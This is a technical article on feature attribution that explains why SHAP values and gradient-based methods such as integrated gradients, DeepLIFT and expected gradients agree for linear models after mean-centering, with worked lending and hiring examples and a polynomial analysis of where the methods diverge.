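# Equivalence of SHAP values and gradient-based attribution methods under mean-centering

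## The attribution methods and the references they use

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's input features. For example, if a lender's model scores an applicant on income, debts and age, an attribution method gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for its share of the score. Developers use attributions to find out why a model made an error, and people affected by a decision can use them as an explanation of it.

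The widely used attribution methods fall into two groups. SHAP values come from game theory and treat the features as players who share a payoff. Gradient-based methods start from the model's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as one feature changes. In a linear model, all these methods return the same numbers after mean-centering, though their formulas look unrelated. Mean-centering subtracts each feature's mean so that the zero input is the mean input. Exact SHAP values are slow to compute for a neural network and gradients are fast, so it matters how closely the methods agree outside linear models.

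### Why an attribution needs a reference

Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ the input and $f(x)$ the prediction. Attribution is difficult even for a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_d x_d$. The obvious attribution for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$, but as Chen, Covert and colleagues observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), this product implicitly compares $x_i$ with 0, which is often an arbitrary value. Their example is a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 and the coefficients change to keep every prediction the same. Comparing each feature with its mean instead gives his gender the same attribution under either coding.

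*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) makes this a general requirement, so a temperature should get the same attribution whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This requires converting the reference temperature along with the input.

Attribution needs a reference for a more basic reason than units. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after one has specified what the input should have been instead. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan trace the same need to the way people assign blame by imagining the cause absent and comparing the outcomes. A neural network always takes $d$ numbers as input, so removing a feature means putting another number in its place.

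That number can come from a baseline, which is a single reference input $b$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual candidates, including the all-zeros vector, the mean input and, for images, a blurred copy. The number can also come from a background distribution of reference inputs, usually the training data. To choose between candidates, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) suggests asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The paper uses all zeros for handwritten digits, because that is the blank background of the images, and the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

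The choice of reference changes the attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained an image classifier against an all-black baseline and found that dark pixels got almost no credit, even where they visibly mattered to the picture, because a pixel that equals the baseline has no difference to explain. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images instead, the dark pixels got a large share. In a second experiment, they explained a mortality model's prediction for a 74-year-old man. Against the general population, age and sex dominated. Against other older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity became much more important. Neither explanation is wrong, because each compares the man with a different group.

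### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in game theory is the starting point for SHAP. A set $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ of players earns a payoff together, and for every coalition $S$ (any subset of the players) there is a number $v(S)$, the coalition value, which is what $S$ would earn alone. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

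The term in brackets is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. The weight in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average of what $i$ adds on arrival, taken over every possible order of the players.

A model is not a game until someone defines $v(S)$ for it. The simplest definition uses a baseline: features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the rest take theirs from $b$,

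$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}}).$$

The Shapley value of this game is the baseline Shapley value.

A small example, adapted from Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, makes the arithmetic concrete. A moving company's model recommends an applicant only if the applicant is male ($x_1 = 1$) and a good lifter ($x_2 = 1$). A network with one ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, can compute this rule:

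$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The applicant $x = (1, 1)$ has a score of 1, and the baseline $b = (0, 0)$ has a score of 0. If "male" is changed first, the input moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and the score stays at 0, then "good lifter" adds 1. In the other order, "good lifter" adds 0 and "male" adds 1. Averaging the two orders gives each feature an attribution of ½. If the baseline is instead $b = (1, 0)$, a man who lifts badly, it shares the first feature with the applicant, so "male" adds 0 and "good lifter" adds 1 in either order. The attributions are then $(0, 1)$.

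With a background distribution, the coalition value becomes an average over reference inputs $X$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

The absent features come from $X$ regardless of the present features' values. The Shapley value of this game is the interventional SHAP value. In Merrick and Taly's example, 10% of applicants are women who lift badly, 40% are men who lift badly and 50% are men who lift well. With both features absent, $v$ is the average score, 0.5. With only "male" present, $v$ is the share of good lifters, also 0.5. With only "good lifter" present, $v$ is the share of men, 0.9, and with both present it is 1.

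| Order of arrival | "male" adds | "good lifter" adds |
|---|---|---|
| male, then good lifter | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| good lifter, then male | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| average | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, so the interventional SHAP value also equals the average of the baseline Shapley values, with each reference input weighted by its probability. Here that average is 0.1 × (½, ½) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 0), which again gives (0.05, 0.45). The last term is zero because its reference input is identical to the applicant, so there is no difference in output to attribute.

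The split is uneven even though the model treats its two features alike. Merrick and Taly consider this an artifact of the input distribution. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar case, find it reasonable because when nine applicants in ten are men, being a man does little to explain why this applicant scores above average. On this reading, the attribution measures how the applicant differs from the others, which is the purpose of the reference.

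*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP to bring six existing explanation methods under one definition. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the coalition value is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with a short list of desirable properties. They defined the coalition value as the conditional expectation $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ and used the interventional version as an approximation that assumes independent features.

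Conditional and interventional SHAP differ when features are correlated. Conditional SHAP draws the absent features from inputs that match the present ones, so one feature carries information about the others. In the hiring example, a good lifter is certain to be male, which raises the value of "good lifter" alone from 0.9 to 1 and changes the attributions to about 0.028 for gender and 0.472 for lifting. For a model that uses only gender, conditional SHAP gives both features 0.05, even though lifting has no effect on the output, while interventional SHAP gives gender 0.10 and lifting 0. Which method to prefer depends on the purpose of the explanation, but the gradient formulas resemble interventional SHAP because they also involve only the function $f$ and the reference inputs.

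The names vary. In their survey of the algorithms, Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "marginal", while Sundararajan and Najmi call it "random baseline Shapley".

All versions involve $2^d$ coalitions, which are too many to evaluate in practice beyond about 20 features. An image with thousands of pixels therefore requires sampling or a method that takes less computation.

### Gradient-based methods

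Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, computes all $d$ partial derivatives of an output in one backward pass. Early explanations of image classifiers simply displayed these derivatives as a "saliency map", with one value per pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that the maps improve substantially if one multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value. The result is gradient × input:

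$$x_i \,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

According to *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), gradients were originally multiplied by inputs to produce sharper pictures, but the paper gives a better reason for doing so. Suppose two investments pay 1.05 and 10 dollars for each dollar put in, and someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The investor can use the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar. The products, 105,000 and 10,000, are attributions because they measure how much of the present capital came from each investment.

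Gradient × input is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, so it implicitly uses the zero input as its reference. Replacing $x_i$ with its difference from the feature's mean $\mu_i$ gives centered gradient × input, $(x_i - \mu_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i(x)$.

Both versions are limited because they use the slope at only one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan illustrate one resulting problem, saturation, with the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets an attribution of 0, although it alone moved the output from 0 to 1. A related problem occurs at thresholds, as with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, where gradient × input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as $x$ passes 10, while the output is still close to 0.

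DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and her co-authors introduced in the same 2016 paper and revised in 2017, deals with both problems by using finite differences. One runs the network twice, on $x$ and on $b$, and records the value going into every nonlinear unit $\sigma$: $z$ for the input and $z^b$ for the baseline. In the backward pass the unit's derivative then gives way to

$$\frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z^b)}{z - z^b},$$

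the change in the unit's output over the change in its input. This is the Rescale rule. (The 2017 paper adds a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.) Linear layers keep their ordinary weights. Multiplying weights and rescaled slopes along every path from feature $i$ to the output, and summing over the paths, gives a multiplier $m_i$, and the attribution is

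$$(x_i - b_i)\,m_i.$$

When $z$ and $z^b$ are nearly equal, the ordinary derivative replaces the ratio, which would be numerically unstable. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT (Rescale) is exactly this modified gradient calculation, which makes it easy to program.

In the saturated network, with $b = 0$ and $x = 2$, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the rescaled slope is ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier is also ½. The attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the network's output.

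Sundararajan, Taly and Yan objected that finite differences do not obey the chain rule in general. Two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring can therefore get different DeepLIFT attributions, and an accident of training may decide which wiring one ends up with. Their alternative, integrated gradients, keeps the true gradient and averages it on the straight line from baseline to input:

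$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

On the saturated network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is again 1. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that about 50 gradient evaluations bring it within 5%. Economists already knew the formula as the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, a continuous counterpart of the Shapley value.

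Integrated gradients still leaves the user to pick one baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, removed that choice with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines $X$ from the background distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\alpha}\left[(x_i - X_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(X + \alpha(x - X)\bigr)\right], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform on } [0,1].$$

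They wanted to use attributions during training, for instance to penalize a network whose attributions vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Computing a full integral for every baseline would be far too slow for that. Because the formula is a single expectation, one can draw a random baseline and a random point on the line together, and they found that one such draw per training example is enough.

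DeepLIFT has a similar counterpart, DeepSHAP. Lundberg and Lee's "Deep SHAP" combined DeepLIFT with Shapley values and used the mean input as its reference. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues instead averaged DeepLIFT attributions over many background inputs. Below, DeepSHAP refers to this later version.

### What the attributions add up to

Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction. It is also called "efficiency" in game theory, "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT papers and "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee.

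Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all produce attributions that sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, the change in output from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. For Shapley values, this holds because the successive gains add up to the total change in $v$ whatever order the features are added in. For integrated gradients, it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient along the line from $b$ to $x$ gives the change in $f$. For DeepLIFT, it holds because each rescaled slope accounts for its unit's whole change in output. Averaging over the background distribution replaces $f(b)$ with the average prediction $\mathbb{E} f(X)$. Gradient × input has no such guarantee, with or without centering.

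The last column below shows each method applied to the hiring network and the applicant $(1,1)$. Methods that let the user choose a single baseline use $(0,0)$, and methods with a background distribution use the applicant pool, whose mean is $(0.9, 0.5)$.

| Method | Reference | Attributions sum to | "male", "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley value | baseline | $f(x) - f(b)$ | 0.5, 0.5 |
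| Integrated gradients | baseline | $f(x) - f(b)$ | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | baseline | $f(x) - f(b)$, with an exception | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Interventional SHAP value | background distribution | $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(X)$ | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Expected gradients | background distribution | $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(X)$ | 0.05, 0.45 |
| DeepSHAP | background distribution | $f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(X)$, with the same exception | 0.05, 0.45 |
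| Gradient × input | zero input, implicitly | nothing fixed in general | 1, 1 |
| Centered gradient × input | mean input | nothing fixed in general | 0.1, 0.5 |

The exception is networks that multiply one unit's output by another's, as in the gates of LSTM networks (an older design for text and other sequences). Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT (Rescale) does not satisfy completeness in such networks, while integrated gradients does. A simple example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$.

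For this applicant, the complete methods give identical attributions whenever they share a reference, but this is partly a coincidence. For the input $(2, 1)$, with the same network and $b = (0,0)$, the output is 2. The baseline Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (Rescale) both give about 1.33 and 0.67. Gradient × input gives 2 and 1, which sum to 3, more than the output. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so methods that share a reference can still divide it differently among the inputs, even in a network with a single nonlinear unit. What must be true of the model, the input and the reference for all these formulas to return the same numbers?

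## Linear models: why all the methods agree after centering

A linear model is enough, as long as every method measures each feature from its mean. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + c$, with a weight $w_i$ for each feature and a constant $c$, and let $\mu_i$ be the mean of feature $i$ in the background distribution. Every method then gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is its weight times its distance from the mean.

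### The proof for SHAP values

The interventional SHAP value starts from the coalition value $v(S)$, the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest come from a random background input. For a linear model this average is

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j.$$

When feature $i$ joins $S$, its term changes from $w_i\mu_i$ to $w_i x_i$ and every other term stays the same. The gain is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ regardless of which features joined earlier. The Shapley value averages this gain over all orders in which the features can join, so it also equals $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$.

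This proof does not need independent features. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are correlated, so only the separate means $\mu_j$ enter $v(S)$. Many statements of the result still assume independence. Lundberg and Lee assume it in their Linear SHAP corollary because they define SHAP with conditional expectations. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a linear model the interventional coalition values equal those computed from the mean input, with no condition on the features. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) requires independence only for the conditional version.

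Correlation between features changes the conditional SHAP values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input $(1, 1, 1)$. The interventional values are $(1, 2, 3)$ under any correlation. Suppose that only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to 0.8, so $x_2$ adds $2 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.4$ if it comes before $x_3$. If it comes after $x_3$, its expected value is already 0.8, so it adds only $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. Averaging over the two orders gives conditional values of $(1, 2.4, 2.6)$, which shifts 0.4 of the credit from the third feature to the second.

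### The gradient-based methods

The partial derivative of a linear model with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ at every point, and the remaining formulas simplify at once.

Centered gradient × input is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ by definition. Integrated gradients with the mean as baseline multiplies $x_i - \mu_i$ by the average derivative on the line from $\mu$ to $x$, which is $w_i$ because the derivative is constant. Expected gradients gives $w_i(x_i - X_i)$ for each random baseline $X$, and averaging over the baselines replaces $X_i$ with $\mu_i$.

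DeepLIFT replaces the slopes of nonlinear units, and a linear network has no such units. Its multiplier for feature $i$ is the sum, over all paths to the output, of the products of the weights, which is again $w_i$. With the mean as baseline, the attribution is $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) uses this linear rule, with the average training input as reference, to approximate Shapley values. DeepSHAP averages $w_i(x_i - X_i)$ over many background inputs and gives the same attribution. Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that averaging over many baselines is the correct approach in general, except for linear models, where one average baseline gives the same result.

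The identity holds for an output that is linear in the features. In logistic regression, the log-odds are linear in the features, but the probability is a nonlinear function of the log-odds. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) therefore explained the log-odds when they used the identity as a sanity check on a linear classifier in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*.

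### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores applicants with

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5,$$

where $x_1$ is the number of years at the current address and $x_2$ the number of missed payments. The average applicant has 10 years and 1 missed payment, so $\mu = (10, 1)$. The applicant to explain has 12 years and no missed payments, so $x = (12, 0)$. The score is 41, against 33 for the average applicant.

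Raw gradient × input gives $3 \times 12 = 36$ for the address and $-2 \times 0 = 0$ for the payments. Every centered method gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ and $-2 \times (-1) = 2$. Computing the Shapley values directly gives the same result. The coalition values are 33 with neither feature present, 39 with the address alone, 35 with the payments alone and 41 with both, so the address adds 6 and the payments add 2 in either order.

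The centered attributions sum to 8, which is $41 - 33$. Because the model is linear, the prediction at the average input and the average prediction are both 33, so methods with a single baseline and methods with a background distribution also agree on the total. The raw attributions sum to 36, which is $41 - 5$, the difference from the prediction for an applicant with zero years and zero missed payments.

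The attributions $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ add up to the model's output of 41 when the starting value is the reference prediction, $f(\mu) = 33$. Lundberg and Lee's corollary instead starts from the model's constant $c$, which in this example would give $5 + 6 + 2 = 13$. The two starting values are equal only if $w \cdot \mu = 0$, as it does when the features already have mean zero. This is true of the linear model of diabetes progression that Sundararajan and Najmi fitted, because the features in that dataset come already centered. The model's constant, 154.15, closely matches the average outcome.

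The raw and centered attributions of a feature differ by $w_i\mu_i$, which is the same for every applicant. Here the differences are 30 and −2. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, add this average contribution back to SHAP values before comparing them with a model's true additive terms, because otherwise a correct SHAP value would look like an error.

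The constant can still change which features look important. The raw method gives the applicant's clean payment record no credit because its value is zero, although it is better than average and raises the score by 2. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the reverse case with a ReLU network trained on 2,000 simulated examples. One feature had a mean of 2 and a true coefficient of 1. Against a zero reference, it should receive an attribution of about 2 on average. Against the mean, its attributions center on zero. Koenen and Wright regard both as valid answers to different questions, and they argue that this difference causes much of the reported disagreement among methods. In a linear model, it is the only possible cause of disagreement among the methods compared here, excluding conditional SHAP.

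In a linear model, removing feature $i$ by setting it to its mean also lowers the output by exactly its attribution, $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, and removing several features lowers it by the sum of their attributions. Using zero as the reference instead of the mean, Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have this property for groups of every size if and only if the model is linear. In a nonlinear model, removing two features together can change the output by more or less than the sum of the separate changes, and then one number per feature cannot match all three changes.

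Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their means, in order of attribution. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional order than with the conditional one. For a linear model, the identity nearly guarantees this result, because a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is replaced with its mean.

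### Three operations called centering

Practitioners use "centering" for three operations. They may subtract the means from the data before training a model. They may take a trained model, subtract the means from its inputs, and adjust the first layer so that the predictions stay the same. Or they may leave the model and its inputs unchanged and set the baseline to the mean.

Adjusting the first layer works as follows. Suppose the layer computes $Wx + a$, where $W$ is its weight matrix and $a$ its bias, the constant it adds. With centered inputs $\tilde x = x - \mu$, the layer keeps its weights and gets the new bias

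$$\tilde a = a + W\mu.$$

Every unit in the network then receives the same number as before, so all predictions and gradients stay the same. The zero input now represents the mean input. In the example, the adjusted model is $3\tilde x_1 - 2\tilde x_2 + 33$ and the applicant's input becomes $(2, -1)$. Ordinary gradient × input gives 6 and 2.

In any network, linear or not, moving the mean into the bias therefore has the same effect as setting the baseline to the mean. The straight line from zero to $\tilde x$ in the adjusted model corresponds point by point to the line from $\mu$ to $x$ in the original, so integrated gradients does not change. DeepLIFT uses the same values at every hidden unit, and the mixtures of input and baseline used to compute the Shapley value also correspond one to one. Gradient × input has no baseline to set, but in the adjusted model it becomes centered gradient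 × input.

Training on centered data can produce a different model. In ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term, centering the features changes only the constant. Without a constant term, it can change the weights. The points $(9, 32)$, $(10, 35)$ and $(11, 38)$ lie exactly on $y = 3x + 5$, but the best line through the origin has a slope of about 3.5. Subtracting the mean, 10, from each $x$ changes the best slope to 3. Neural networks have bias terms, but they learn by many small steps from random initial weights, and shifting the inputs changes those steps. A network trained on centered data usually ends up with different weights, and its attributions may differ because they explain a different function.

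### Shifting the inputs

Subtracting the mean is a special case of adding a constant $v_i$ to each feature and adjusting the bias so that the model's outputs stay the same. The attributions can still change, depending on the reference.

| Method | Attributions after the shift |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | change by $v_i$ times the partial derivative |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or baseline Shapley value, baseline left at the same numbers | change in general, because those numbers now describe a different input |
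| The same three methods, baseline shifted with the data | unchanged |
| Interventional SHAP, expected gradients and DeepSHAP, background shifted with the data | unchanged |
| Centered gradient × input, mean recomputed | unchanged |

If the lender adds 1 to both features, the applicant's values become $(13, 1)$ and the model becomes $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 4$. The score is still 41. Raw gradient × input changes from $(36, 0)$ to $(39, -2)$, so the clean payment record now appears to count against the applicant. The mean becomes $(11, 2)$, and the centered attributions are still 6 and 2.

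In 2017 Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues made this point with a neural network in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They trained a network on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, keeping the weights the same and changing the first-layer bias to cancel the shift. The two networks made the same predictions and had the same gradients on every image, but gradient × input gave different attribution maps for the two networks, as did integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map for both.

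Kindermans and his co-authors concluded that a method is unreliable if its explanations change under a shift that has no effect on the model. Integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline failed this test because zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the method compared the same digit with two different images. Such mismatches are easy to overlook. In Ancona and colleagues' MNIST experiments, pixels ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so a zero baseline is a uniform grey image, not the blank one it would be in the usual coding.

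Sundararajan and Najmi's requirement about temperature units, affine scale invariance, avoids such mismatches because the unit conversion also applies to the baseline. Integrated gradients, baseline Shapley values and conditional SHAP all satisfy it. The mean is a practical reference because it moves with the data automatically, provided one computes it after the shift.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

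Most preprocessing also rescales the features. Z-scoring, the standard recipe, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so that $z_i = (x_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. To keep the predictions of a linear model the same, each weight must grow by the factor $\sigma_i$. The factor cancels in the product:

$$(w_i\sigma_i)\cdot\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} = w_i(x_i - \mu_i).$$

If the standard deviations in the example are 4 and 0.5, the applicant's z-scores are 0.5 and −2, the new weights are 12 and −1, and the products are again 6 and 2. Dividing by the standard deviations without subtracting the means gives inputs of 3 and 0 and products of 36 and 0, the same as raw gradient × input. Gradient × input therefore matches SHAP after z-scoring because z-scoring subtracts the means.

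For nonlinear models the cancellation follows from the chain rule. Scaling a feature by a factor $c$ multiplies its distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides its partial derivative by $c$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove this cancellation for a family of methods that includes both integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, likewise explain that shifting and scaling the input and the baseline leaves the attributions unchanged if the model is adjusted to match.

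*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates this on house prices in New Taipei City, using a Gaussian process (a flexible nonlinear regression model) with six features and the average house as the baseline. The input values for one house were quite different with and without normalization, but its integrated gradients were identical. According to the paper, any change that normalization does cause must come from how training tunes the model's parameters.

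Weights and gradients on their own change with the scale. In the example, z-scoring changes the weights from 3 and −2 to 12 and −1, so the address looks 1.5 times as influential as the other feature before z-scoring and 12 times as influential afterwards. This affects LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model around it on z-scored data. To compare LIME's output with other methods, Carmichael and Scheirer first divide each weight by $\sigma_i$ and adjust the constant to match. In the example, this turns 12 and −1 back into 3 and −2, and the constant 33 back into 5.

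### When a nonlinear model is linear enough

The proofs above use linearity only at the points where the methods evaluate the model. Centered gradient × input uses the slope at $x$, and integrated gradients uses the slopes on the line from the mean to $x$. The baseline Shapley value uses the outputs at all $2^d$ mixtures of $x$ and the mean. Expected gradients and interventional SHAP use the corresponding lines and mixtures for every background input. If the model equals the same affine function, with weights $w$, at and immediately around all of these points, these methods all return $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ however the model behaves elsewhere.

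This holds if the model is affine on a box (a range of values for each feature) whose interior contains $x$ and every background input. Such a box also contains the mean, the lines and the mixtures.

The methods may disagree even if the model is linear on real data. Ancona and colleagues extend their equivalence proof to models that are linear only on the inputs of a particular task, but the baseline and the mixtures must also be in that domain. When features are correlated, they often aren't. For example, mixing a tall adult's height with a small child's weight could produce a person who is 190 centimetres tall and weighs 20 kilograms, and a model that is linear on real people may be highly nonlinear there.

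DeepLIFT has a further requirement because it also uses the values inside the network. Each nonlinear unit must have a constant slope between its values at the baseline and at the input, so that the rescaled slope equals the true derivative. A network can compute a linear function overall because the nonlinearities in its units cancel out, and DeepLIFT may then differ from the other methods. ReLU networks are piecewise affine, so they can meet these conditions for some inputs and fail them for others.

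## Curvature and interactions: integrated gradients and Shapley values from one baseline

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a method can measure it at any point and get the same result. When a model curves, the slope changes from point to point, and when features interact, the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Attribution methods can then disagree even if they share a baseline. For polynomials, we can work out exactly when this happens by finding how each method divides a single term among the features and then adding up the terms.

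For a single baseline $b$, let $\delta_j = x_j - b_j$ be the difference between feature $j$ and its baseline value. A fair comparison with gradient × input uses $\delta_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i(x)$, which is the ordinary version if $b$ is zero and the centered version if $b$ is the mean.

### How each method divides one term

Consider a single term

$$T = c\,\delta_1^{k_1}\delta_2^{k_2}\cdots\delta_d^{k_d},$$

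with degree $K = k_1 + \cdots + k_d$ of at least 1. The term is zero at the baseline, so a complete method must divide exactly $T$ among the features.

Differentiating $T$ with respect to $x_i$ multiplies it by $k_i$ and removes one factor of $\delta_i$. Multiplying by $\delta_i$ restores that factor, so gradient × input attributes $k_i T$ to feature $i$. These attributions sum to $KT$ rather than $T$, which is wrong for every term of degree two or higher.

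Integrated gradients takes the same product all along the line from baseline to input. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, each distance is $\alpha\delta_j$. The derivative contains $K-1$ such factors, so it is $\alpha^{K-1}$ times its value at the input, and the attribution is

$$k_i T\int_0^1 \alpha^{K-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{k_i}{K}\,T.$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) derive in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that each feature gets a share proportional to its exponent.

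The exponents in a term $T$ don't affect the baseline Shapley values. $T$ is zero until all its features have left the baseline, so the last one to change adds all of $T$. If $T$ has $s$ features, each comes last in $1/s$ of the orders, so the term contributes $T/s$ to each feature's Shapley value.

| Term | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_1^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
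| $\delta_1\delta_2$ | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $\delta_1\delta_2\delta_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| $\delta_1\delta_2^2$ | 1, 2 | ⅓, ⅔ | ½, ½ |
| $\delta_1^2\delta_2^2$ | 2, 2 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The numbers are multiples of the term's value, one for each feature in it. (DeepLIFT has no such rule, because its result depends on how the network computes the term.)

All three methods are linear in the model, so the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the functions' attributions. One can therefore expand a polynomial in powers of the $\delta_j$, divide each term among the features, and add up each feature's shares. The same procedure works for functions that equal their Taylor series around the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that, under a continuity condition, a gradient-based method's treatment of single terms determines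 its attributions for every such function.

A coarser expansion is enough for the Shapley value. Fumagalli and colleagues group the Taylor terms that contain exactly the same features and show that each group sums to the pure interaction of those features, the part of the output that no smaller set produces. The Shapley value divides each pure interaction equally among its features, whereas integrated gradients divides each Taylor term in proportion to the features' exponents.

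*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) compares the methods on the function $f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. At the input $(1, 2)$ with a zero baseline, the linear term is 1, the cubic term is 4 and the output is 5.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 + 4/3 = 7/3 | 8/3 | 5 |
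| Baseline Shapley value | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 | 5 |

Gradient × input counts the cubic term three times. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both account for the whole output, but integrated gradients ranks $x_2$ first, while the Shapley value ranks $x_1$ first.

Moving the baseline changes the terms, because they are written in powers of the distances from the baseline. With $b = (0, 1)$ the same function becomes $2\delta_1 + 2\delta_1\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2^2$, and at $(1, 2)$ the three terms are 2, 2 and 1. Integrated gradients now gives $(10/3, 5/3)$ and the Shapley value gives $(7/2, 3/2)$. The gap between them has fallen from 2/3 to 1/6 because it comes only from the cubic term, which is now a quarter as large.

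### Which functions keep the equality

Integrated gradients matches the baseline Shapley value on a term when all its exponents are equal, so that $k_i/K = 1/s$ for every feature in the term.

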